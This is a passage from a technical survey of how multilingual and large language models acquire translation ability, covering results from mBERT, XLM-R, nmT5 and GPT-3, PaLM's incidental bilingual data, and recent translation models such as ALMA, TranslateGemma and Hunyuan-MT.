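To remove the shared vocabulary, the researchers marked every word with its language, so that English "Paris" and French "Paris" became unrelated items. This made little difference. But when they gave each language its own first six layers, accuracy on Chinese entailment fell from 68.3 to 37.4 per cent, where guessing would score 33. The two languages therefore had to share enough of the network, but did not need to share vocabulary.

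Wu, Conneau and colleagues think that this works for the same reason as unsupervised translation. They trained separate BERT models on single languages and found that a simple linear mapping could align their vectors quite well. If languages produce similar patterns anyway, a network with limited capacity can save space by using one pattern for all of them. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) found that the lower part of multilingual BERT aligns the languages, while the upper part handles the task and matters little for transfer.

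Wikipedia contains some translated articles, so multilingual BERT may have seen translations. But the experiment with web text makes it unlikely that matching articles were the main cause, since scores on two of the three tasks fell by only about 2 points.

### Adding sentence pairs: XLM and XLM-R

Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether sentence pairs would improve such a model. Their model, XLM, used masked language modelling on Wikipedia in 15 languages and, in one version, a second method called translation language modelling. This joins a sentence and its translation into one text and hides words in both. An example might be

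The ___ opens at nine. Le musée ___ à neuf heures.

The first missing word could be "shop", "bank" or "museum" based on the English alone, but the French word "musée" shows that it is "museum". Similarly, "opens" helps the network predict "ouvre" in the French sentence. The network can make these predictions only by connecting words across the two languages, which should bring their vectors closer together. The program also restarts the position numbering for the second sentence, so that corresponding words tend to have similar position numbers.

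The main test was XNLI, a set of entailment questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages besides English. After fine-tuning in English, XLM answered 71.5 per cent correctly without sentence pairs and 75.1 per cent with them. Adding the pairs raised the Swahili score from 64.6 to 68.4 per cent. Even without pairs, XLM did better than LASER, the sentence encoder trained on 223 million of them, which scored 70.2 per cent. English also improved with pairs, from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent, which suggests that some of the gain came from additional training and not from a better connection between languages.

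Facebook's next model supported this suspicion. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, found that Lample and Conneau had stopped training too early. With longer training and other improvements, the version trained without sentence pairs rose from 71.3 to more than 75 per cent, about the same as the version trained with them, so they left sentence pairs out of the new model, XLM-R. It learned from more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages and scored 80.9 per cent on XNLI, 14.6 points more than multilingual BERT.

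XLM-R showed that a model could do very well on this test without a parallel corpus. Conneau and colleagues did not report adding sentence pairs to the better-trained model, so the result leaves open whether they would have helped. They also found that in a model of fixed size, where all the languages shared its capacity, going from 7 languages to 100 lowered average accuracy on XNLI from 71.8 to 67.7 per cent. They named this effect the "curse of multilinguality". The drop was smaller in larger models.

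XNLI measures only one kind of connection between languages. *Linguistic Entity Masking to Improve Cross-Lingual Representation of Multilingual Language Models* (2025) notes that multilingual BERT and XLM-R do less well at finding translations in large collections of sentences, because their training does not explicitly reward matching vectors for a sentence and its translation.

### nmT5: does the gain survive in larger models?

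Kale, Siddhant and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *nmT5* (2021). They further trained Google's mT5, a multilingual encoder-decoder model pretrained on more than a trillion tokens of web text. Some versions got only more monolingual text, while in others 10 per cent of the training text came from a collection of 55 million sentence pairs. The scores are averages over question answering, parsing of user requests, finding names and summarisation.

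| Further training | 1.3 billion parameters | 3.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 56.7 |
| Monolingual text | 49.5 | not reported |
| Monolingual text and translation language modelling | 49.7 | not reported |
| Monolingual text and ordinary translation | 53.5 | 57.6 |

In the smaller model, translation language modelling was hardly better than training on more monolingual text, while training on ordinary translation added 4 points. How useful the same sentence pairs are can therefore depend heavily on the training method. On question answering, Bengali gained 15 points over monolingual training, from 59.0 to 74.0, but English did not improve. This would be expected if the translations helped the model apply what it had learned in English to other languages.

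The total gain was 7.2 points in the smaller model but only 0.9 in the larger one. Kale and colleagues concluded that larger models may need less parallel data. The results suggest this, but they cover only two model sizes. In the smaller model, extra monolingual text accounted for 3.2 of the 7.2 points. No version of the larger model was trained with such text for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 0.9 points came from translations.

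The gain persisted where labelled examples were scarce. With only 100 English questions for fine-tuning, further training with translations raised the larger model's score from 45.0 to 57.2, but with 80,000 questions it added just 1 point. Training the smaller model with translations also closed about 70 per cent of the gap between it and the larger model trained without them, so developers could to some extent choose between more translations and more parameters.

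### Multilingual translation and NLLB-200

Researchers had meanwhile found another way to translate between two languages without parallel text for them. Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google trained one network on many language pairs and added a marker to each source sentence to indicate the target language. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that the network could perform zero-shot translation, meaning translation between languages that were never paired in its training data. For example, a network trained on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish pairs can translate Portuguese into Spanish directly. Adding a small number of sentence pairs for the new combination was enough to make the translations satisfactory.

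Zero-shot translation still depends on parallel text, because each language must be paired with at least one other, but it needs far fewer corpora. Connecting 100 languages directly would take 4,950 parallel corpora, while pairing English with each of the others takes 99. Languages with few sentence pairs also benefited from sharing a network with languages that had more. Google later trained a system for 103 languages on more than 25 billion sentence pairs. According to Conneau and colleagues, the encoder of such a system did about as well on XNLI as multilingual BERT, which was trained without sentence pairs. Even a very large amount of parallel text therefore gave no obvious advantage in representing meaning across languages.

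For translation itself, Meta (formerly Facebook) went back to paying for human translations. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes NLLB-200, a system for about 200 languages that Meta released that year. Its developers mined the web for hundreds of millions of sentence pairs in languages with little parallel text. Since mining tends to work worst for the languages that most need pairs, they also commissioned NLLB-Seed, a small parallel corpus with about 6,000 sentences in each of 43 languages. Translators also produced Flores-200, the test collection the developers needed to measure their progress.

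The commissioned training sentences were a tiny fraction of the data, but they covered languages for which the cheaper methods had failed. The people who translated them knew what their work was for, unlike most translators whose work ended up in Europarl or CCMatrix.

### The position in 2022 and later revisions

By 2022 it was clear that a model could learn representations shared across languages from monolingual text, and that sentence pairs brought at most a moderate improvement once the model was large and well trained. Sentence pairs mattered more for translation. Monolingual text was enough when the languages and subjects were similar, but a few tens of thousands of sentence pairs gave better results even then. Systems for distant languages often worked only with sentence pairs. *Machine Translation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists very different languages and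 scarce text as weaknesses of unsupervised translation.

Later work has qualified the finding that vocabulary hardly matters. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) varied how much of a bilingual model's token vocabulary went to each language. As before, this had little effect on transfer between languages, but a larger share generally helped the model use the same stored facts in both. When the researchers switched off the neurons that a model used for a fact in one language, its recall of that fact in the other language also got worse, but usually by much less. A model that transfers skills well between languages may therefore still store much of its knowledge separately for each.

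All the pretraining experiments described here used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and most tested encoders that cannot generate text. They also left in the translations that web pages and Wikipedia already contain. The ablations of 2025 and 2026 addressed this by controlling the translations in the training text from the start. Leino and Tiedemann again found little effect on shared representations, while the 2026 study of mixed-language documents found a large effect on translation.

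## 2019 to 2024: how general language models came to translate

The developers of multilingual BERT and XLM-R collected text in many languages. OpenAI meant its 2019 model GPT-2 to learn from English, and was surprised that it could translate a little French. Larger models soon translated much better, although nobody had deliberately given them a parallel corpus. Researchers searched the training text for an explanation and found millions of translations.

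### GPT-2 and its ten megabytes of French

GPT-2 had much the same design as the first GPT, but its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on WebText, a collection of about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and rated well. OpenAI removed pages in languages other than English.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gave a theoretical reason to expect that a language model could learn tasks without special training. People demonstrate many tasks in ordinary writing, including translation, and a large enough model should learn these tasks as it learns to predict the text. In a small earlier example, a network that Liu and colleagues trained to write Wikipedia articles also learned to translate names.

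To get a translation from GPT-2, the researchers wrote a prompt, a text for the model to continue. The prompt listed several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and a French translation, and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. On the WMT 2014 test, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English to French, slightly worse than word-for-word replacement with an automatically built dictionary. From French to English it scored 11.5, higher than Artetxe and colleagues' word-for-word replacement but lower than their first unsupervised system. By 2019 the best unsupervised system had reached 33.5.

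GPT-2 translated better into English than into French because it had learned to write English very well and only needed to recognise some of the French. A strong language model had made up for a weak translation model in IBM's systems too.

A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of WebText, or 0.025 per cent. Unsupervised translation systems typically used about 500 times as much French. But some of WebText's French came with a translation. One writer had put "Je ne suis pas un imbecile [I'm not a fool]" in the middle of an English sentence. Another page explained that "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" means "Patented without government warranty". The six examples that Radford and colleagues print seem to have been written by journalists and internet users explaining a phrase rather than by professional translators. The researchers did not count such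 passages or train a model without them, so the examples show only that GPT-2 could have learned from translations.

### GPT-3 and the foreign text in English collections

GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on far more foreign-language text than GPT-2, about 7 per cent of its training data by word count. *Beyond English* (2025) lists 3.6 billion tokens of French, 2.9 billion of German and 0.3 billion of Romanian in that data. The table gives BLEU scores from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) for prompts with different numbers of example translations.

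| Direction | No example | One example | 64 examples | Best unsupervised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| German to English | 27.2 | 30.4 | 40.6 | 35.2 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.1 |
| English to French | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 |
| English to German | 24.6 | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 35.2 |

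A single example nearly doubled GPT-3's score from Romanian to English. A model cannot learn Romanian from one sentence pair, so GPT-3 must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the example mostly showed it which task to do. With 64 examples, GPT-3 beat the unsupervised systems in all three directions into English, but it trailed them by 14 points from English to Romanian. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggests this may be because GPT-3 reused GPT-2's token vocabulary, which OpenAI had built from almost entirely English text. The small amount of Romanian in the training data could be another reason.

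OpenAI knew that GPT-3's training text mixed languages, sometimes within a sentence, but did not publish a count of the translations in it. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined six collections that developers had used as English text. They ran a language detector on every line, or on a sample of lines from the largest collection, and estimated that each collection contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens, always less than 1 per cent of its text.

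They then checked 200 of the supposedly foreign lines from each collection by hand. In an open copy of WebText, 175 lines contained only foreign text, four mixed it with English and two contained a translation. In C4, a much larger web collection that its developers had already filtered for English, 22 lines were mixed and four contained a translation. These counts probably miss some translations, because a French line followed by its English version on the next line would count as purely foreign. Some translations covered only a single word, such as a Japanese word glossed as "college".

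The foreign text affected what the models could do. RoBERTa, an English model similar to BERT, was better at identifying parts of speech in languages that appeared more often in its training text (the correlation was about 0.6 to 0.7). A language's similarity to English mattered less. This helps explain how "English" models came to know other languages. But Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not test translation or compare the effect of translations with that of other foreign text.

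### Counting the translations in PaLM's training text

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) made that comparison for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, half of them from social media conversations and about a quarter from web pages. The researchers used the term "incidental bilingualism" for bilingual text that had entered this data unintentionally, and they searched for text that combined English with any of 44 other languages.

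PaLM processed its training text in blocks of 2,048 tokens, which often contained parts of several documents. The researchers split the blocks at document boundaries and called each piece an instance, so an instance is a document, or part of one, that PaLM could process at once. A program then labelled the language of every token. An instance counted as bilingual if it had at least ten consecutive English tokens and at least five consecutive tokens from one of the other languages. By this definition, 1.4 per cent of the instances were bilingual.

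In a sample of 100 English–French instances, the researchers found only 20 with translations, including the abstract of a mathematics paper in English and then in French. In another 20, the two languages were related more loosely, for example by a summary or an explanation. In 24, unrelated English and French text appeared on the same page. Another 21 cited names or titles in the original language, ten contained code-switching, and five were errors by the program.

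To find translations automatically, the researchers split the bilingual instances into sentences and matched them by their LaBSE vectors. The method resembled the one Schwenk and colleagues had used to mine the web with LASER, except that it matched sentences only within the same instance. The researchers discarded pairs if one sentence was more than twice as long as the other or if the two were nearly identical. After this filtering, 0.34 per cent of all instances still had at least one sentence pair.

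Briakou and colleagues put the total at more than 30 million sentence pairs, although their counts for the individual languages add up to about 28 million. French had 6.6 million pairs but Gujarati had only 5,333, and French, German, Spanish and Italian accounted for about 72 per cent of the total. The true number is higher, because the method did not count translated words and phrases, translations between two languages other than English, or sentences whose translation fell into a different block.

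Languages with more monolingual text also had more instances with translations, with a correlation of 0.94. PaLM translated better from French than from Gujarati, but it had much more of both sentence pairs and ordinary text for French, so this comparison does not show which of the two made the difference.

The sentence pairs from PaLM's training text were good enough to train an ordinary translation system. A French-to-English Transformer trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of WMT pairs and 42.0 for one trained on all 41 million WMT pairs. When a stricter similarity threshold reduced the PaLM set to 1.5 million pairs, the system trained on them scored 38.4, compared with 36.5 for one trained on an equal number of WMT pairs. This test could not show how much PaLM itself had learned from the pairs.

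The researchers also noticed that people often mark translations with labels such as "French:", "FR:", "Français:" or "Traduction:". They tried these labels in prompts for PaLM and measured the results with chrF, a score like BLEU that compares sequences of characters instead of words. When the prompt contained no example translations, writing each language's name in that language raised the average score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0. Most of the gain came from PaLM answering in the right language more often, 97 per cent of the time instead of 69. With five example translations in the prompt, the wording of the labels made no difference.

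This could mean that PaLM had learned the labels from the translations in its training data. But the Arabic name for Arabic raised that language's score from 20.0 to 50.9, even though the researchers had found no such label among the Arabic sentence pairs. A word in Arabic script may simply make the model more likely to continue in Arabic.

### Removing the translations

To measure the effect of the translations, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models of the same kind, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They sorted the text into four groups: English (84.4 per cent), other languages (14.1 per cent), bilingual text without translations (1.0 per cent), and text with translations (0.5 per cent). In successive versions, they replaced the translations with other bilingual text, then all the bilingual text with text in other languages, and finally all the non-English text with English.

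The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English, using prompts without example translations. "Four languages" means French, German, Spanish and Italian, the ones with the most text.

| Training text | 1 billion, four languages | 8 billion, four languages | 1 billion, all 44 | 8 billion, all 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.5 | 24.0 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
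| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

When trained without the translations, the smaller model lost 59 per cent of its score for the four languages, while the larger one lost less than 8 per cent. With five example translations in the prompt, the smaller model's score fell from 14.8 to 8.9 and the larger model's from 30.4 to 27.4. The translations, which made up half a per cent of the text, had therefore given the smaller model much of its ability to translate. The comparison may understate their effect, because the models trained without them received extra bilingual text instead.

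Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of weaker evidence, such as bilingual text without translations or similar words in related languages. But the English-only results allow another explanation. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on "English only" still scored 17.3, and almost all of its ability was in languages written in the Latin alphabet. Some foreign text evidently remained in its training data, as in the collections that Blevins and Zettlemoyer examined. If the larger model could learn that much from this text and from similar spellings, it may also have learned from translations that the filter had missed. Its smaller loss may therefore mean that it still needed translations, but fewer of them.

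Both models were also trained on only about 105 billion tokens, which Briakou and colleagues acknowledge was probably too few for the larger one, with 8 billion parameters. With longer training, the version without translations might have caught up, as happened with XLM, or the complete version might have pulled further ahead because it would have been trained on more translations too. PaLM is almost 70 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much PaLM depended on translations.

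The loss was also greater for languages with less text. With five examples in the prompt, the larger model's score fell by 10 per cent for the four languages with the most text, 13 per cent for the middle group, which includes Russian and Korean, and 24 per cent for the rest, which includes Hindi and Lao. The last group's score was only 6.6 points before the fall, so its percentage is less reliable. But the pattern is consistent with the nmT5 experiments, in which sentence pairs helped the larger model most when it had few labelled examples.

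### Translated words and phrases

Models could still translate after researchers had removed sentence pairs from their training data. In *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether smaller translated fragments could explain this, such as the name "Beijing News" followed by the Chinese name in brackets in a newspaper article. Programs that look for translated sentences miss these fragments.

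They searched the English and Chinese parts of the web collection mC4. In the Chinese part, for example, their program looked for pieces of English, translated them into Chinese with a commercial system and compared the result with the surrounding text. A close match meant the page already contained a translation. The program sorted what it found into translated sentences, translated words or phrases, and code-switching. In the Chinese part, it found 2,462 documents with translated sentences and almost 2 million with translated words.

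The researchers then further trained BLOOM, the multilingual model that Lin and colleagues also used, on each type of text separately. For each type, they also trained a control version on the same amount of text chosen at random from the same collection. The table shows COMET scores for the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, with five example translations in the prompt.

| Further training text | Passages | Chinese to English | Control | English to Chinese | Control |
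|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated sentences | 0.36 million | 61.57 | 55.26 | 69.98 | 63.71 |
| Translated words | 1.16 million | 60.77 | 57.47 | 72.47 | 68.23 |
| Code-switching | 1.90 million | 59.22 | 57.95 | 69.35 | 69.26 |

The original model scored 54.55 and 67.88. Translated words brought it to about the same level as translated sentences did, slightly lower into English and higher into Chinese. This surprised Fu and colleagues, who suggest that the much larger number of translated words may explain it. The controls support this explanation. Translated sentences scored about 6 points above their control in both directions, while translated words scored 3 to 4 points above theirs with more than three times as many passages. A passage with a translated sentence was therefore probably more useful than one with a translated word, but passages with translated words are much more common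 on the web.

The effects were much smaller in the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. Translated sentences raised its Chinese-to-English score from 60.38 to 61.79, but translated words lowered it to 58.15, which was still better than the control's 56.51. Neither type improved translation into Chinese. BLOOM's pretraining data already included such text, so the larger version may have had little left to learn from it.

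These results mean that removing translated sentences from a training collection may still leave thousands of foreign names, titles and terms next to their English equivalents. Journalists, web editors and bilingual people probably wrote many of these fragments, so the fragments are further from the professional work that Yamada has in mind.

### Balashov's local and global learning

In *Translation in the Wild*, Balashov argues that translations that appear close together explain only part of language models' ability to translate. He proposes two sources. "Local" learning uses bilingual text within one context window, the text a model can process at once. PaLM's sentence pairs and the translated words that Fu and colleagues found are both local in this sense. "Global" learning uses texts on the same subjects scattered across the training data, such as an English article on climate change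 and a German one on *Klimawandel* that appear at different points in training.

Training adjusts the same parameters for both articles, which mention many of the same names, dates and relationships, though the model never compares them directly. If the network represents "climate change" and *Klimawandel* similarly, what it learns from one article can improve its predictions in the other. Balashov expects this kind of learning and learning from occasional translations to reinforce each other. Similar representations make it easier to learn from a translation, which then makes the representations of other words more similar. He compares this with the EM algorithm behind IBM's word alignments.

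Unsupervised translation and multilingual BERT had already shown that models can learn connections between languages mostly from separate texts. For evidence from large language models, Balashov cites studies of their internal states. In one, Clément Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 two prompts. The first asked for the Italian translation of the German word *Buch* (book), and the second for the Chinese translation of the French word *citron* (lemon). They copied the internal state from the first prompt into the model while it was processing the second. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. At a middle layer, it gave *limone*, the Italian for lemon, and at a late layer, *libro*, the Italian for book.

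The middle result suggests that the model represents the meaning of a word separately from the language of the answer, but it does not show how the model learned this. Llama 2's training data also included translations, and local learning could produce the same kind of representation. The experiment also used single words with clear equivalents, and the model may handle whole sentences differently.

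Fu and colleagues tested global learning more directly. They removed every Latin letter from the Chinese text and every Chinese character from the English, and trained a small model from scratch on what remained. The model was too weak to write translations, so they measured how well it predicted human ones, using perplexity, which is lower when text is easier to predict. Perplexity on Chinese sentences fell from 243 to 180 when the prompt contained the English original and five example translations. For English sentences prompted with the Chinese original and examples, it rose from 66 to 82.

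The effect on translation into Chinese disappeared when the researchers wrote out all numbers as words, or gave each language its own layers. They conclude that shared digits and symbols give a model a starting point for connecting two languages. Balashov cites a similar finding from small models trained on artificial languages, which developed common representations much more readily when the languages shared some tokens. But Fu's model may only have learned to repeat the numbers in the English sentence. The five Chinese examples in the prompt could also have made the next Chinese sentence easier to predict. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned from separate English and Chinese texts how to translate.

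### What would test the hypothesis

Balashov derives three predictions from his hypothesis. Models should translate common phrases in a fixed, fairly literal way, because the translations appeared in their training text, but should paraphrase unusual phrases. Removing the translations from the training text should harm larger models less than small ones. Models should also be able to translate between languages that never appear together in their training text, such as Gujarati and Swahili.

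None of these would settle the question. Common phrases also appear more often in monolingual text, so a model could handle them differently without having memorised any translations. The PaLM ablation fits the second prediction, but larger models might also be better at learning from the few translations that a filter misses. A model could connect Gujarati and Swahili through local translations between each language and English, as Google's multilingual translation system did for Portuguese and Spanish.

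Balashov also proposes an experiment in which researchers would train two copies of an existing model on a language pair that is new to it, one on text in both languages without any translations and the other only on sentence pairs. If the first copy learned to translate, this would support global learning. The second should be good at direct equivalents but have trouble when a sentence depends on context or knowledge of the world. The experiment would be affordable, but an existing model already has representations shared by many languages, and some of them may come from translations in its earlier training data. The experiment could therefore show that a model can learn to translate a new language pair without new translations, but not that it could have learned to translate without any.

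A stronger test would be to train models from scratch, remove translated words as well as sentences, and vary how much the texts in the two languages have in common. Local learning needs translations but no other overlap between the texts. Global learning should work much less well if the texts cover different subjects, just as unsupervised translation worked less well in that case. The from-scratch experiments of 2025 and 2026 control the translations in this way but do not vary the subject matter.

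## 2023 to 2026: how translation data are used in current models

GPT-3 and PaLM had learned to translate without training text selected for that purpose. The smaller open models of 2023, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, still translated much worse than specialised systems such as NLLB-200. Developers trained them further on sentence pairs to close the gap and found that a well-trained model needs surprisingly few pairs. Since then, developers have also used language models to produce far more parallel text than human translators could.

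### From general model to translator

Early attempts to train large language models to translate used as much parallel text as possible, as neural machine translation had. BigTranslate's developers trained Meta's LLaMA on more than 300 million sentence pairs and gained at most about 4 points. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such quantities helped by training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to translate English into Russian with between 10,000 and 20 million pairs.

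The COMET score was highest with 10,000 and 100,000 pairs and then fell. With 20 million, the model did about as well as a network of the same design trained only on those pairs, so the additional training had erased the benefit of pretraining. BLEU kept rising despite the fall in COMET, probably because the training pairs were worded like the test. MPT-7B, which was a weaker translator to begin with, improved with every increase in the number of pairs. This suggests that a small number is enough only for a model that has already learned both languages.

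Xu and colleagues trained ALMA in two stages. They first trained LLaMA-2 on up to 20 billion tokens of monolingual text in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English. They then trained it on 58,000 human-written sentence pairs. In this second stage the model learns to predict only the tokens of the translation, as an ordinary neural translation system does, but unlike such a system it can already generate text when this training begins.

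Across ten translation directions, ALMA scored more than 12 points higher than LLaMA-2 on both BLEU and COMET, and it beat the largest NLLB model, which has 54 billion parameters. Training on one billion tokens of monolingual text, which took 18 hours on 16 processors, was enough to match NLLB. The 58,000 sentence pairs used to train ALMA came from the WMT tests of 2017 to 2020 and from Flores-200. People had originally translated these sentences to evaluate machine translation.

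Tower, which the translation company Unbabel and its academic partners released in 2024, also started from LLaMA-2 but used parallel text in both stages of training. About a third of the 20 billion tokens in the first stage were sentence pairs.

The third stage of the recipe, preference training, compares translations of the same sentence. Xu's group added it to ALMA in 2024. For each source sentence they collected the human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA, and had automatic measures choose the best (y₊) and the worst (y₋). Training then minimised

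loss = −log σ(β × [log P(y₊ | x) − log P(y₋ | x)]) − log P(y₊ | x)

where x is the source sentence, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model gives the better translation a log-probability of −20 and the worse one −18. The first term is −log σ(−0.2) = 0.80. If training changes the two values to −17 and −22, the term falls to −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. The second term keeps the better translation probable in its own right.

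The automatic measures often scored a machine's translation above the human one, so the human translation could no longer be assumed to be the right answer. *X-ALMA* (2024), which extended the approach to 50 languages, reports that every stage of its training recipe improved the results. Results also improved, especially for translation into English, when WMT pairs were added to a collection that repeats the same English sentences for every language, but not when more text of that repetitive kind was added.

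### How many sentence pairs a pretrained model needs

*Salute the Classic* (2025), by Pang, Ye and colleagues, revisited the problems Koehn and Knowles had described in 2017, when a neural system needed about 15 million words of parallel text to match a phrase-based one. Pang's team trained Llama 2 to translate German into English. The 7-billion-parameter version did best with 100,000 sentence pairs, scoring 41.6 BLEU, and got worse with 5 or 10 million. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 43.6 with 10,000 pairs, 42.5 with 100,000 and 40.0 with 10 million.

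The result depended on how much of a language the model had met in pretraining. The table describes translation from English.

| Language | Share of Llama 2's pretraining text | Effect of adding sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.17% | Sharp improvement with the first 10,000 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | Sharp improvement with the first 10,000 |
| Ukrainian | 0.07% | Marked improvement between 100,000 and 500,000 |
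| Hebrew | Less than 0.005% | Gradual improvement throughout |

German made up only 0.17 per cent of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens, but that is still about 3.4 billion tokens, compared with fewer than 100 million for Hebrew. Four languages are too few to separate the effect of the amount of text from that of other differences, such as script. But ALMA and Tower, neither of which had been tuned for Hebrew, also did poorly on it, scoring 0.7 and 2.5 BLEU, while Llama 2 reached 19.8 after training on English–Hebrew pairs.

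Large language models also kept some of the weaknesses of earlier neural systems. A version trained on translations of the Quran turned a line of film dialogue about examining a crime scene into "If you do not, you will not be able to help her." The 7-billion-parameter model correctly translated 35 per cent of words that occurred only three or four times in the test, compared with 42 per cent for an ordinary Transformer. The language model was far better with long texts. It scored 38.4 BLEU on documents of more than 500 words, although it was trained on pairs of single sentences, while the Transformer's score fell almost to zero.

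Pang and colleagues conclude that large language models have removed machine translation's dependence on bilingual data for major languages. Their conclusion holds for the sentence pairs that a developer has to add after pretraining. Llama 2's pretraining text very probably already contained translations, as PaLM's did. Pang and colleagues also suggest that adding too many new pairs may disturb what the model learned from those translations.

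### The newest translation models

Later developers kept the stages but changed where the sentence pairs came from.

| System | Text for further pretraining | Sentence pairs for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA (2023) | Up to 20 billion tokens, monolingual | 58,000, written by people |
| Hunyuan-MT (2025) | Monolingual web text, OPUS and ParaCrawl; amounts not stated | About 3 million, then 268,000; human and machine-made |
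| TranslateGemma (2026) | None beyond Gemma 3's own pretraining | Up to 10,000 machine-made examples per language pair, plus human translations for smaller languages |

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how its researchers made the examples. For each language pair, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, translate a million passages of web text twice each. They kept the passages where one translation was most clearly better than the other, and had Gemini produce 128 translations of each. From these they kept the translation that scored highest on MetricX, a neural quality metric. Making 10,000 examples for one language pair therefore required 1.28 million translations at this stage. Across the 85 pairs covered, the method yields at most 850,000 examples.

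The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes translations, programs score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Most of the scoring programs do not need a human translation for comparison, but one of them was trained on errors that professional annotators had marked in WMT entries from 2020 to 2023. Human work still guides the training, though more of it now consists of judging translations. Yamada counts such quality assessment among the ways in which translators teach AI.

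The 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma model averaged 3.09 on MetricX, where 0 is the best score and 25 the worst, compared with 4.04 for the original model. The 12-billion version scored 3.60, also better than the original 27-billion model. The human evaluation is stronger evidence, because training had rewarded good MetricX scores. Professional translators marked errors in ten translation directions, and the 27-billion model improved in seven. Its error score for English to Marathi fell from 4.7 to 3.1. The two directions into German hardly changed, and Japanese to English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4, because the model mistranslated more names.

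Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model for 33 languages, including Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian and Kazakh. Its 3 million training pairs combine old WMT tests, human translations between Chinese and these minority languages, and output from the general model DeepSeek-V3. For the final 268,000, human experts checked the examples that automatic scoring had rated inconsistently. One reward in the reinforcement learning uses word alignment, which IBM developed for the Hansard, to check whether technical terms are translated correctly.

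Other developers use similar methods. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) combines monolingual and parallel text in further pretraining, then uses 100 sentence pairs for many uncommon translation directions, such as Urdu to Bulgarian. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained Qwen-MT on trillions of "multilingual and translation tokens", a figure that does not separate translations from other text.

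In November 2026 the Japanese company Preferred Networks released four translation models for 53 languages, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters. The company's *PLaMo 3 Translate* credits their quality to refined training data, obtained by comparing candidate translations in a tournament, by back-translation, and by repeatedly training a model on selected output of its own. In the company's tests, the smallest model beat specialised models more than 30 times its size at translating between Japanese and other languages.

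### General and specialised models at WMT

WMT's 2023 findings paper was titled "LLMs are here but not quite there yet". The 2024 paper said that the era of large language models had arrived but machine translation was not solved, and the 2025 paper called for an end to easy tests. By then the main question was whether a specialised language model could still beat a general one.

In September 2025, two months before the WMT 2025 conference, Tencent reported that its models had come first in 30 of 31 language pairs. The ranking available at the time was based on automatic measures. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that this ranking might favour systems that use such measures to choose among candidate translations, and that human evaluation would replace it. Tencent had also used an automatic quality measure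 as a reward in training. In the human evaluation, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for most of the language pairs judged.

The automatic ranking therefore probably exaggerated the advantage of specialised training. The clearest benefit of such training is that a model with 7 or 12 billion parameters can compete with much larger ones, which matters to anyone who pays for computing or wants to translate on a phone.

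### Sentence pairs and other abilities

All these systems use translation data to improve translation. The BLOOM study by Lin, Martins and Schütze also tested other abilities. Yamada, who cites it as "Zhu et al.", describes it as covering pretraining, continued pretraining and instruction tuning, but its experiments cover only instruction tuning. The table shows how 10,000 filtered pairs changed the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model.

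| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Translating sentences from English | 69.1 | 70.3 |
| Translating sentences into English | 72.4 | 72.3 |
| Translating words from English | 43.1 | 45.5 |
| Answering questions within one language | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 58.1 | 59.5 |

The gains on tasks other than translation were small, but about as large as those on sentence translation. A thousand pairs, repeated 50 times, gave most of the benefit. Quality mattered more than quantity. Training on 10,000 unfiltered pairs raised the average by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.2 for filtered pairs. In the researchers' source, fewer than 20 per cent of the English–Hindi pairs and about 45 per cent of the English–Spanish pairs scored well on an automatic quality measure.

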